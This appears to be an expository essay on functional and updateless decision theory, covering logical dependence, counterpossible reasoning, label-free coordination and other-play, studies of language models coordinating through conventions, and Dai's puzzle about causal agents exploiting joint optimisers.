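Treating dependence as a matter of degree would make the comparison fair. Let d be the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the prediction depends on the agent's choice. The advantage of taking one box is then 1,000,000d − 1,000 dollars, which passes smoothly through zero when d is 0.001. The best action still switches suddenly at that point, but the value of each option changes gradually. This answers MacAskill's objection if something determines d.

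MacAskill doubts that one algorithm's choice bears on a different algorithm's. Most ways of predicting people do not involve running their algorithm. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, or might have painted a box in the agent's favourite colour, expecting the agent to take it. FDT seems to treat these links as statistical regularities, and so to recommend taking two boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which motivated the theory. MacAskill reports Demski's suggestion that defenders of FDT could accept this. MacAskill thinks the theory would then lose much of its appeal, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

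Defenders of FDT can also assign a small d to some of these cases. If a tenth of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that affects how they reason about such boxes, an agent among them who supposes that this reasoning leads to a different choice should suppose that it does so for the others too. A prediction based on nationality would then depend slightly on the agent's choice, perhaps too slightly to matter.

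### Twins in exchanged case

MacAskill also argues that there is no fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means the same in both countries, the calculators compute different functions, but if the foreign convention is reversed, they compute the same function in different notation. MacAskill holds that there are just two physical processes, and that the choice between the two descriptions is arbitrary. If so, FDT's advice is arbitrary too.

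One reply is that the agent only has to ask whether knowing one algorithm's output would help it work out the other's, not whether the algorithms are the same. If we know what the ordinary calculator shows, we know what the foreign one shows, whatever the minus sign means.

A prisoner's dilemma between twins written in different languages shows how this could work in practice. One twin is in a red room and runs on a program in the language C. The other is in a blue room and runs on a program in a language called c, which is identical to C except that upper-case and lower-case letters have exchanged meanings. The two program texts therefore have hardly a letter in common. The first twin reasons as follows:

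1. Suppose that FDT outputs "cooperate" for an agent in a red room whose twin is in a blue one. Some sequence of computational steps then leads to that output.
2. If "red" and "blue" are exchanged throughout, the sequence is still a valid computation. FDT therefore also outputs "cooperate" for an agent in a blue room whose twin is in a red one.
3. Translating a program from C to c never changes what it does, so the twin in the blue room cooperates.
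4. The same steps starting from "defect" show that both twins would defect.

Mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection, so the twin cooperates. The argument relies on what the twin can infer from the supposition, and does not require deciding whether the two texts are "the same algorithm".

However, the method requires an exact translation. Step 2 would fail if the program broke ties by the colour of the room, and step 3 would fail if the translation sometimes changed what the program did. There is usually no exact translation between two agents that approximate UDT in different ways. The example of the exchanged-case twins therefore resolves the worry about notation, but it doesn't help with Alice and Bob.

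A useful translation must also work for many inputs and preserve what the actions do in the game. Without these requirements, any two deterministic programs match under some relabelling in a single decision with two actions. If one cooperates and the other defects, they match once we swap the names of the second program's actions. An agent free to choose the relabelling after seeing the outputs could therefore claim a match with any such program.

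### Grading the dependence

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a recent reply to MacAskill, bases a decision rule on such translations. The agent first works out what causal decision theory recommends and the payoff it expects from doing that. It then looks for relabellings under which some other process computes the same input-output rule as its own decision process. For each candidate, it finds the rule that would be best if adopting it also determined what the other process does. It weighs this against the chance that the match is false and causal reasoning is correct, much as in the weighted formula. The agent takes the causal option unless some candidate beats it.

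The agent can identify matches by ordinary methods, such as comparing code, checking that two different programs perform the same task, or feeding both processes many inputs and looking for one on which they differ. It can also use randomised trials to test whether a predictor's record depends on the decisions themselves or on something correlated with them, such as a gene. The match may be partial, as when two negotiators from the same culture might respond alike to a low offer but differ in everything else.

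The rule does not remove the abrupt changes, and the post says there are more of them than MacAskill described. An agent takes both boxes if the prediction is based on nationality, and usually does so if it comes from a shrewd judge of character. It takes one box if the predictor simulates its reasoning. But if the agent is clever enough to tell whether it is in the simulation, its best rule is to take one box when simulated and both when real. According to the post, these changes are reasonable because each occurs where the agent gains or loses a match it can use.

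That explains the changes caused by a difference in what the predictor does, but it is less helpful when the difference lies in how the agent describes its partner. Suppose Alice tests Bob's program on a hundred games like the one they are about to play, and it makes the same choice as her program in 82 of them. The statement "Bob's program computes the same rule as mine" is false, so she gives it no weight and defects. The statement "Bob's program will match mine in this game" has a probability of about 0.82. If she uses that as the weight and expects Bob's program to defect otherwise, cooperating is worth 2.46 and defecting is worth 1. The tests therefore support either action, depending on which statement she weighs. Some of the 82 matches may also be due to chance.

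More precise measures of similarity have the same problem. Shared code does not reliably predict shared outputs. If Alice measures similarity by outputs instead, she must still decide which inputs to count, because programs that agree on 999 inputs out of 1,000 may disagree on the only one that matters to her decision. A graded measure therefore removes the jump for a fixed description, but the advice can still jump when the description changes. Some defenders of FDT accept this and treat the graph as a practical model that different agents may reasonably draw in different ways.

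### What conditioning counts

Conditioning avoids many of these difficulties, since Alice needs only her probability for each of Bob's actions given each of her own. However, she may then take into account correlations that her choice does not control.

The standard example is the smoking lesion. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory*, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, while people without it have a 1% risk. Smoking itself is harmless and worth 1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth 1,000,000. Suppose half the population has the lesion, and 90% of those people smoke, compared with 10% of everyone else. About 89% of smokers and 11% of non-smokers then get cancer. An agent that conditions on its action values smoking at 109,000 and refraining at 892,000, so it refrains. An agent that treats its action as an intervention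 gives itself a 50% risk either way. It values smoking at 501,000 and refraining at 500,000, so it smokes.

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) identifies this as what statisticians call confounding. In Sjölander's model, one equation determines whether a person has the lesion, another uses that to determine whether they smoke, and a third uses both to determine whether they get cancer. Conditioning compares people who smoke with people who don't, and these groups differ in how common the lesion is. Intervening replaces the equation for smoking with a fixed value for everyone and leaves the lesion as it was.

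Alice and Bob's approximations have the same structure as the smoking lesion problem. Ideal UDT corresponds to the lesion, Alice's output to smoking, and Bob's output to cancer. An agent that deletes the equation for its own action will smoke and defect, while an agent that conditions on its action will refrain and cooperate. Anyone who wants to smoke and also cooperate with a similar partner has to explain why the two common sources should be treated differently.

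Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish predictors from lesions by pointing out that only a predictor builds an accurate model of the agent's reasoning. This distinction explains why FDT both smokes and takes one box, but it doesn't help Alice, because Bob is working out what UDT recommends and has no model of her.

They also describe a test that uses commitments. A causal decision theorist would commit to taking one box before the prediction, but would refuse to commit to not smoking, since the commitment wouldn't affect the lesion. Alice would likewise gain nothing by committing to cooperate, because Bob would never learn of it. But the test also counts against cooperation that FDT recommends. If people and aliens independently discovered the same decision theory, a commitment by one side wouldn't change what the other did, yet FDT treats their choices as dependent.

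Supporters of conditioning often respond with the "tickle defence". An agent that notices its own urge to smoke already has the evidence about the lesion, so smoking provides no more, and the agent can condition and still smoke. But the defence can remove useful correlations as well as unwanted ones. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an agent following this version of evidential decision theory also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Likewise, Alice should defect if her inclination to cooperate already provides all the evidence about ideal UDT that her action could.

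*Operationalizing FDT* gives another case, in which the correlation is purely logical. An agent proves that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money does nothing to prevent its death. An agent that conditions on its choice burns the money, because the proof implies that it will then survive. An agent that intervenes on its own output keeps the money. According to the post, this situation probably could not arise, because it is hard to see how an agent could prove such a statement if its death had no connection with its choice.

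Conditioning also fails when an agent is certain of what it will do. If Alice gives cooperation a probability of zero, the probability that Bob cooperates given that she cooperates is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an evidential agent that is certain it will take two boxes takes two, whatever else it knows about the problem.

### Attempts to define the supposition

Both methods therefore need to specify what an agent should suppose about other algorithms when it considers an output that its own algorithm will not produce. Soares and Fallenstein described two early attempts in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, one based on graphs and the other on searching for proofs. One obstacle is that anything follows from a contradiction. If FDT recommends one box, then "FDT recommends two boxes" is mathematically false. Schwarz points out that,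 by ordinary mathematical reasoning, this false statement implies that the second box is empty, that it contains a million dollars, and that it contains a round square.

Even if an agent could block these inferences, the supposition would be ambiguous. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists several ways to imagine that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Addition might work normally except for this pair of numbers, the plus sign might stand for subtraction, or the numeral 1048 might refer to another number. Alice faces a similar choice when she supposes that her algorithm outputs "cooperate". Bob's program is unaffected if she imagines an exception for her program on this one input, but his output changes too if she imagines that the reasoning they share reaches a different conclusion.

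The essay speculates that an agent could identify the suppositions from which everything is provable and rule them out, leaving only the action that FDT actually recommends. Even if this worked, it would not show how well Alice would have done by choosing otherwise, or what Bob would have done.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) includes the missing information in its model. It defines a set of allowed "universes" in which the players' policies are related in specified ways, rather than holding the other players' policies fixed when one player deviates. A relation might arise naturally, as between genetic relatives, or by design, as when an agent is made to play against itself. When an agent considers an action to which its current policy gives zero probability, it concludes that it is not in the actual universe. It then uses a "dependency distribution" over the allowed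 universes to predict what would follow.

This makes conditioning well defined where ordinary probability leaves it undefined. If the distribution includes only universes in which Alice and Bob act alike, Alice expects Bob to cooperate when she considers cooperating. If their policies vary independently, she learns nothing about his choice by considering her own. Someone still has to specify the distribution, and doing so already determines how far one player's choice bears on the other's.

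*Operationalizing FDT* tries to derive the relations between algorithms instead of assuming them. The agent starts with an intuitive guess, in the form of a graph, about which logical facts depend on which. The graph implies that some facts should be independent once others are known, so the agent checks whether its probabilities fit and revises the graph if they don't. The check works only for facts the agent is still uncertain about. For facts it already knows, the agent might return to an earlier state of its beliefs, or count two facts as dependent when their shortest proofs share steps. Under the second method, the outputs of two different programs can be dependent because the programs use some of the same reasoning. According to the post, a complete theory would have to do without the intuitive guess.

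Given the graph, the agent must still make two choices about how to set its own node. The first is whether to ignore what it has observed downstream of that node. This matters in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver rescues a stranded agent only if the driver predicts that it will pay once it reaches town. An agent in town knows that it has been rescued, and according to the post it pays only if it ignores that knowledge. The second choice is whether to cut the arrows that lead into its own node. Alice has observed nothing about Bob, so only the second choice matters to her. If she cuts the arrow from ideal UDT to her output, Bob's output stays fixed and she defects. If she keeps the arrow and conditions on her output, she cooperates. The post's formulation cuts the arrows, but its author is unsure which option is better.

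## Matching moves when roles and labels differ

The weighted rule uses the term u(x, x), the agent's payoff when its partner makes the same choice. This term means nothing until the players know which of the partner's moves counts as "the same" as each of the agent's. In the prisoner's dilemma, the names "cooperate" and "defect" seem to show which moves match, but a different description of the same game could use other names.

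Whether an agent can coordinate with its exact copy can depend on how their options are named. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails with a penny, and each gets 1 if they match. An agent facing its exact copy can pick heads because it comes first alphabetically, and it will win. In a second game, each player gets 1 only if they differ, so the same rule always loses. Yet swapping the names of one player's options turns the first game into the second, and ordinary game theory analyzes both games the same way. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* concludes that superrationality, by contrast, must treat options differently depending on their names.

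Copies can win the second game if something distinguishes them, such as the numbers in Dai's two-number problem. They then have different roles and may no longer want to make "the same" choice in both.

### The guard and the inmate

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a prisoner's dilemma with two roles. An experimenter clones a deterministic agent, randomly makes one twin a guard and the other an inmate, and tells each twin its own role. They cannot communicate. The payoffs are as follows, with the inmate's first:

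| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| Inmate defects | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

Defecting gains either player 2 if the other cooperates and 4 if the other defects, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. An agent that doesn't yet know its role can average each policy over the two roles:

| Policy | As inmate | As guard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
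| Cooperate in both roles | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Cooperate only as inmate | −5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Cooperate only as guard | 5 | −4 | 0.5 |
| Defect in both roles | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

The formula in *Functional Decision Theory* leads both players to defect, which is the last row rather than the first. The agent sets the node FDT(P, G, x), the function's output given the agent's beliefs P, graph G and observation x. So the guard sets FDT(P, G, guard) and the inmate sets FDT(P, G, inmate). Neither node is downstream of the other, because a function can return one action for guards and another for inmates without contradiction. The guard therefore treats the inmate's action as fixed and defects, and the inmate defects by the same reasoning.

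Adding a computation upstream of both nodes does not help, because setting a node cuts the arrows leading into it. The agent has to set an upstream node for its whole policy, with the four rows of the table as the possible values. It then cooperates in both roles, as a UDT 1.1 agent does.

The post originally described mutual defection as a fault of FDT but not of UDT. After a reader pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies, the post's author added a note that the objection applies to the formula in the paper but not necessarily to that version. Both theories therefore have a version that chooses single actions and defects here, and another that chooses policies and cooperates.

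Choosing a policy also removes the need to say which moves are "the same". If the guard's moves were called "left" and "right" and the inmate's "red" and "blue", the four averages would be unchanged. Two players with different code could each calculate these averages and find the same best policy. The guard's move and the inmate's move then correspond because together they make up that policy.

This works only if the players average over the roles in roughly the same way. Let g be an agent's chance of becoming the guard. A policy of cooperating in both roles is worth 3 + g to the agent, and a policy where only the guard defects is worth 11g − 5, so the agent prefers the guard to defect when g is above 0.8. Clones facing a fair draw both have g = 1/2. But suppose Alice and Bob run different algorithms, and the experimenter makes Alice the guard nine times in ten. Alice's best policy is for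 only the guard to defect, which is worth 4.9 to her, while mutual cooperation is worth 3.9. Bob's best policy is for only the inmate to defect, which is worth 4.1 to him, while mutual cooperation is worth 3.1. When they get their usual roles, each follows the policy they calculate to be jointly optimal, and both defect.

### Two suits with no shared order

Now replace the numbers in Dai's problem with ♠ and ♣, and replace the copy with a player who runs a different algorithm. Each player still gets $10 only if the two choose differently. Both players find the same two winning mappings:

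- ♠ chooses A and ♣ chooses B
- ♠ chooses B and ♣ chooses A

Exact copies would break this tie the same way, but different algorithms may store the symbols differently and list the mappings in different orders. If each breaks the tie in its own way, they choose the same mapping only half the time, and each gets $5 on average, the same as if they had tossed coins.

A weak convention barely helps. If each player independently prefers the first mapping with probability r, they agree with probability r² + (1 − r)², so r = 0.6 gives an expected gain of only $5.20, and r = 0.9 gives $8.20. Suits are a poor basis for a convention, since alphabetical order puts clubs first while many people list spades first. The numbers and letters in Dai's version are better, because anyone used to the alphabet is likely to pair 1 with A. Players who can read each other's code or exchange messages can agree on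 an order.

In other games, differences between the algorithms are harmless. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes an agent that sees the result of a coin toss and asks for either $10 or $20. It gets nothing if a simulation of it, shown the opposite result, asks for a different amount. A UDT 1 agent may ask for $10, depending on its prior, but a UDT 1.1 agent always asks for $20. A different algorithm that also chooses policies would ask for $20 too if it replaced the simulation, because "ask for $20 whatever the coin shows" is the only best policy. Such differences are also harmless in the guard and inmate game.

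A small difference in code matters most when several policies tie for best and one player's part of one policy works badly with the other player's part of another. If there are k such policies and each player breaks the tie independently at random, they coordinate with probability 1/k. A near tie can also prevent coordination if each player estimates the payoffs with some error, because they may disagree about which policy is best.

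*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of tie using symmetries, which are ways of relabelling a game that leave it unchanged. The paper puts two equilibria in the same group if one of these relabellings turns one into the other. If exactly one equilibrium is alone in its group, the players can single it out without using labels. In the game with two suits, exchanging ♠ and ♣ turns one winning mapping into the other, so nothing in the game's structure favours either.

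Players may also find it hard to identify the symmetries. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that characterising a game's symmetries is as hard as deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their nodes. Even when the symmetries are known, finding an equilibrium that respects them is generally as hard as finding a Brouwer fixed point, a standard hard problem. Fast methods exist for special cases, such as games with very many known symmetries. In a big game, though, two players with different amounts of computing power may not find the same symmetries.

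### Other-play

Researchers who train AI agents study the same difficulty as "zero-shot coordination", in which agents trained separately must cooperate the first time they meet. In the usual training method, self-play, one learner controls both players and improves their policies jointly by trial and error. This causes no trouble in two-player games like chess and Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because a policy from one optimal solution is still optimal against a policy from another. In cooperative games, pairing policies from different optimal solutions often gives a worse result. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that learn to avoid collisions by swerving left or right. Each training run settles on a side at random, so robots from separate runs crash half the time.

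*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates its solution with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever, and they score 1 point if they pull the same one. Without labels they can only guess, so they score 0.1 on average. If matching on one of the levers scores only 0.9, both players can identify that lever because it is the only one of its kind, and they score 0.9 by choosing it. Guessing among the other nine would score about 0.11 on average. Self-play would never choose the 0.9 lever, because a pair trained together can settle on any of the others and score 1.

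Other-play trains an agent with a partner that follows the agent's policy under a random relabelling. If J(π₁, π₂) is the expected reward when the players follow policies π₁ and π₂, self-play maximises J itself, while other-play maximises

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random from all the game's symmetries. A policy that relies on an arbitrary label scores badly, because the relabelled partner usually relies on a different one.

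For UDT, this means the best joint policy for two copies may be wrong for two different algorithms. In the game with two suits, other-play cannot improve on $5. Suppose the players also had an option C that paid each of them $6 if both chose it. Copies should ignore C and collect $10, while players who share no way to break the tie should both take C.

Hu and colleagues also argued that other-play is the best rule that separate designers could agree on, and that no designer would gain by dropping it while the others kept it. They tested it in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Agents trained with other-play scored higher with independently trained partners than self-play agents did, and in preliminary tests they also did better with human partners.

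### What other-play leaves unsettled

Treutlein and colleagues found a gap in the optimality argument, which assumes that only one policy maximises the other-play score. To make the problem precise, they defined a label-free coordination game in which each designer receives a randomly relabelled version of a task, trains policies for all its seats, and contributes the policy for one seat. The designers may agree on a training algorithm but not on labels.

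Their counterexample has two levers and two rounds. The players get 1 for pulling the same lever and −1 for pulling different ones, and after the first round each sees what the other did. They have to guess in the first round. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their levers or both switching. Either plan has an expected total of 0.5, and both score equally under other-play. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they always pull different levers in the second round after matching in the first, and the expected total is −0.5.

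Treutlein and colleagues repaired the method by adding a tie-breaking function that ranks the tied policies, and proved that the repaired method is optimal in the label-free game. Their function was a randomly initialised neural network that scored every possible history of play. Each designer trained up to 32 policies and kept the one with the highest average score. All the designers had to use the same network, just as Dai's copies need the same list of mappings.

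They were dissatisfied with this solution because it requires designers to agree on an arbitrary network, and the problem was supposed to forbid that kind of agreement. A less arbitrary preference, such as favouring simple plans, could justify repeating a successful lever. In other games, though, they thought every policy that is optimal under other-play relied on an arbitrary choice. They proposed that designers share only high-level ideas, not code, parameters or random seeds, but acknowledged that nobody had drawn a clear line between an idea and an implementation detail.

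Other-play also requires the designers to know the symmetries in advance. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn a broader class of relabellings by interacting with the environment. This method improved coordination between separately trained agents, but it considers only one-to-one relabellings, and its success depends heavily on the policies used to learn them.

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, avoid having to list the symmetries by rewarding the agents for acting unpredictably during training. They prove that with a large enough reward, an idealised form of training reaches the same policy from every starting point, and that this policy respects all the game's symmetries. In practice, they usually have the trained agents always take their most probable action. This gave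 nearly perfect coordination between separate training runs in Hanabi. But in Yokai, another cooperative game, a reward large enough to make all the runs agree produced an extremely poor policy.

Most of these experiments compare runs that differ only in their random seed, so they provide little evidence about players with different code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained other-play agents in Yokai with 22 implementations that differed in details such as network design and learning schedule. They discarded 11 whose agents played poorly even with their training partners. The remaining agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from a different one, not a meaningful difference. This is encouraging for players who share a method but not its details, though the study covered one game and one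 training method, and the same team produced all the implementations.

Players who agree to ignore arbitrary labels still have no basis for choosing when every option is alike. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026), two agents had to pick the same card out of five, with the colours and positions scrambled differently for each. Other-play gave them no reason to prefer any card. The researchers then let each agent see where its partner was directing its attention during seven rounds of pointing before the final choice. Separately trained agents coordinated better with this signal than with any other method tested, in this game and two others. The signal is a form of communication, so it would not help the players in Dai's problem, who cannot interact before they choose.

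### Language models and natural conventions

Language models can use the meanings of labels, which other-play deliberately ignores. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this helps them coordinate. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10, and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can give up 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, or she can signal for free by leaving a light on or off. Bob can also decline to guess, for a small reward.

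Removing the wall guarantees a total of 5. If Bob always guesses, signalling does better only when Alice is more than 75% sure that he will read the light as she intends. The models often signalled anyway. Gemini 3 Pro used "on" to mean cat, while GPT-5.2 treated "on" as the natural signal for dog. When models wrote complete policies as computer code, many used alphabetical order but applied it differently. Putting "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off" makes "on" mean cat, but treating off as 0 and on as 1 puts "off" first, so "on" means dog. German reverses the order of the animals, since *Hund* precedes *Katze*.

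Hayler and colleagues then told the models that their partner was an identical instance of the same model. A model with a consistent idea of the natural convention could have used this to earn the full 10, but coordination got worse. As Alice, GPT-5.2 had removed the wall in about 75% of cases. It now did so in only about 5%, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. Believing that its partner was a copy made it give up the safe option of removing the wall, although it had no policy that worked for both roles. Gemini 3 Pro did coordinate with itself, because it used its convention consistently.

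Meaningful labels helped in some games. In one, models independently wrote code that paired the letters A and C with the numbers 1 and 2 in order, and they coordinated almost perfectly. Methods that ignore labels would have taken a safe option with a lower payoff. But labels can also compete with payoffs. When one lever had a slightly higher payoff than the others and a different lever had a big red arrow on it, some models chose the higher payoff and others chose the arrow. Even when there is a single best joint policy, players can fail to coordinate if they disagree about whether to look for it.

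Most of the models in these tests date from late 2025, and newer ones gave mixed results. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

Giving the models a shared instruction worked better than relying on their own sense of what is natural. Hayler and colleagues told the models to reject any plan that depended on a convention they could swap for an equivalent one. The models then consistently removed the wall, and failures fell in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five of nine for GPT-5.2. The instruction helped less when the models wrote complete policies as code. It also made them too cautious in games where they could have established a convention during play. Hayler and colleagues consider it an open problem how to avoid this caution without losing reliability.

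## Who gains when joint optimisers meet best responders

Two players who want to coordinate can fail because they label their moves differently. A joint optimiser can also lose to a partner who understands the joint plan but defects. The optimiser's losses depend on how common such partners are and whether it can recognise them.

Suppose the members of a large population meet in random pairs to play the standard prisoner's dilemma once. A share f are joint optimisers who reason so similarly that they all make the same choice. The rest are best responders, who always defect in this game. Everyone knows f, but nobody knows which kind of partner they have.

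If the optimisers cooperate, each gets 3 from another optimiser and 0 from a defector, an average of 3f. If they defect, each gets 1. They therefore cooperate when f is above 1/3, the same threshold that the copy weight had to reach earlier. A defector then gets 4 from an optimiser and 1 from another defector, an average of 4f + (1 − f) = 3f + 1.

| Share of optimisers | Optimisers earn | Defectors earn | Population average |
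|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

While the optimisers cooperate, the defectors earn 1 more than they do. The optimisers could close the gap by defecting, but this would lower their own payoff if they make up more than 1/3 of the population. If their share of the population is f and a fraction x of them cooperates, their average payoff is 1 + x(3f − 1), which rises with x when f is above 1/3. When f is 1/2, switching from universal cooperation to universal defection would cut their payoff from 1.5 to 1. A single optimiser would gain by defecting while the others cooperated, but they all reason the same way, so it can't expect them to cooperate if it decides to defect.

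A defector has no reason to convert unless doing so would get the optimisers to start cooperating. Otherwise it would meet the same partners and earn 1 less. Suppose 34 of 100 players are optimisers. Each has a one in three chance of meeting another, so cooperating earns exactly 1, the same as defecting, and suppose they defect. If one defector converts, the 35 optimisers cooperate and earn 1.03 each, so the convert gains 0.03. The remaining defectors earn 2.06 each, up from 1, so every defector would prefer somebody else to convert.

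### Two optimisers and one causal agent

In 2009 Dai posed a three-player version of this problem, later known as "2TDT-1CDT". CDT is causal decision theory, and TDT is timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. Omega has built two AIs that follow TDT and cannot modify themselves. One wants paperclips and the other wants staples, so they have no goal in common. A human designer supplies a third AI, and Omega shows that AI's source code to the other two. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play a prisoner's dilemma, without telling either which opponent it has. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0.

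Suppose the designer submits a causal agent. Each TDT agent has an even chance of facing the other TDT agent, so cooperating has an expected payoff of 5/2 + 0/2 = 2.5, while defecting has a payoff of 1. Both TDT agents therefore cooperate, and the causal agent gets 6 whenever it plays. If the designer submits a third TDT agent instead, all three cooperate and it gets 5. So the designer should submit the causal agent, even if the designer follows TDT.

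| Players | Each TDT agent earns when it plays | Each causal agent earns when it plays |
|---|---|---|
| Three TDT | 5 | – |
| Two TDT, one causal | 2.5 | 6 |
| One TDT, two causal | 1 | 1 |
| Three causal | – | 1 |

Dai first presented the puzzle as proof that TDT is not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent following the theory would sometimes want to replace it. With high enough stakes, a TDT agent in the third seat would turn itself into something that defects. Dai later used the puzzle to question the basis for calling UDT a clear advance in decision theory. Supporters had argued for UDT partly by claiming that agents following other theories would want to become more like UDT agents, but a causal agent surrounded by UDT agents has no such wish.

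The table also shows a case that favours conversion. If two of the three agents are causal, either can raise its payoff from 1 to 2.5 by adopting TDT, provided the others know about the change. But it would earn 6 if the other causal agent converted instead. The puzzle therefore refutes the claim that causal agents always want to convert, but does not rule out that they sometimes do.

### Deterring defectors

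Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the two TDT agents decided to defect whenever the designer submitted a causal agent. The designer would then get 1 by submitting a causal agent and 5 by submitting a TDT agent, and so would submit the TDT agent. If the designer submitted a causal agent anyway, the TDT agents would each lose 1.5 by carrying out the threat.

A threat works only on someone who takes it into account. Another participant imagined two children, Alice and Bob, born into separate populations of TDT agents. Alice follows TDT, but a random mutation makes Bob follow CDT. Nobody can see the difference, so Bob's neighbours cooperate with him and he does better than Alice. A mutation does not respond to incentives, so punishing Bob would not have prevented it.

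In a large population, the optimisers could agree to stop cooperating once defectors exceed some small share. If they stopped at 10%, their payoff would fall from 2.7 to 1, so the policy makes sense only if it deters enough potential defectors. Those potential defectors might also commit to defecting whatever the optimisers do, like a driver in chicken who throws away the steering wheel. Yudkowsky considered it an open question who commits first.

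He also asked how Omega's two TDT agents came to exist. If submitting a causal agent were the sensible choice for every designer, the designers of the other two would have done the same, and all three agents would earn 1. A player profits from defecting only if they have a reason to defect that the other players lack.

### Small groups

Another reply to Dai attributes the causal agent's advantage to the size of its group. Suppose two groups enter a prisoner's dilemma tournament. Each group's members can coordinate perfectly with one another, and each group chooses in advance the strategy that maximises its own members' average payoff. If one group is much smaller, it defects, the larger group cooperates, and the smaller group's members earn more on average.

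With the standard payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, whatever the partner does. A group should therefore cooperate if it makes up more than a third of the population, regardless of the other group's strategy. If the groups make up 60% and 40% of the population, both cooperate and everyone earns 3. If they make up 80% and 20%, the larger group cooperates and earns 2.4, while the smaller defects and earns 3.4. Both groups reason in the same way, but members of the larger group earn less because they care about more people. They still wouldn't want to change, because their group would be worse off if its members became selfish.

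Dai answered that TDT agents do not gain the advantage when they are the minority. With two causal agents and one TDT agent, the causal agents still defect, and the TDT agent earns no more than they do. Group size can explain why a minority gains, but something else must explain why a minority of TDT agents does not gain from a causal majority.

One could answer that causal agents never form a group in the relevant sense. Each chooses as if nobody else's choice depended on its own, so each is a group of one and defects however many others resemble it. This explains the asymmetry, but it also brings back the difference between the decision theories, which the reply was meant to eliminate.

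Dai also doubted that TDT agents care about one another at all. A TDT agent would attack another and take its resources if it could do so without bad consequences for itself. Two agents may cooperate because their choices are linked without caring about each other's welfare. The person who had proposed the small-group reply admitted having trouble stating the difference between caring about similar agents and being clever enough to cooperate with them.

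That person then suggested how the right decision theory might produce something like concern. Imagine an agent that has just woken up, with its utility function in a sealed envelope. Before opening it, the agent can commit to cooperating with every agent ever in the same position. This would probably raise total utility, and so the expected utility of an agent that doesn't yet know its utility function. Having committed, the agent would not kill a sleeping member of the group to steal five dollars, even after opening the envelope. But this requires the agent to set aside its preferences as well as its observations. UDT requires it to set aside only its observations, since UDT evaluates policies by the utility function the agent already has.

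### The red room

A minority of joint optimisers with a distinguishing mark might be able to exploit the majority and gain as much as causal agents do. Suppose everyone follows UDT, with 99% of the agents in blue rooms and 1% in red rooms. The agents in red rooms might reason that they are too few to affect what the others do, and defect. The agents in blue rooms would still cooperate, because nearly all their partners are also in blue rooms. Those in red rooms would then earn 3.97 and those in blue rooms 2.97.

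The argument depends on when the agents learn their room colours. An agent choosing a policy before the assignment has a 99% chance of a blue room and a 1% chance of a red one. Cooperating in both is worth 3, while cooperating only in blue rooms is worth 0.99 × 2.97 + 0.01 × 3.97 = 2.98. An updateless agent therefore cooperates in both, and keeps to this policy after finding itself in a red room. The person who proposed the example noticed this and concluded that the agents would defect only if their room colours were already part of their prior beliefs.

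If every agent has a different serial number, each belongs to a minority of one. If that were a good reason to defect, everyone would defect and earn 1. Yudkowsky similarly argued in 2009 that if small groups all reason that they are small enough to defect, they form one large group whose choices are linked. An agent can't escape this by adding random noise to its reasoning, because the others would have the same motive to add noise.

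Dai also replied to the red-room argument, arguing that marked UDT agents would cooperate if they became the majority, whereas causal agents would keep defecting. Marked UDT agents therefore have the causal agents' advantage only while they are rare.

### Passing for a similar agent

Others consider the puzzle harmless because it is familiar. Defectors who know that the players' choices aren't linked gain from joint optimisers who believe they are, just as someone who can cheat gains among people who believe nobody can. Any decision theory that allows for mistaken partners will recommend taking advantage of them.

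Dai objected that nobody in the example makes a mistake. The optimisers know that some partners are causal agents and give the right probability to meeting one. They cooperate because 3f, which already allows for exploitation, is more than 1. A defector needs only to behave differently without its partner being able to tell. It doesn't need to deceive anyone or know which theory it follows.

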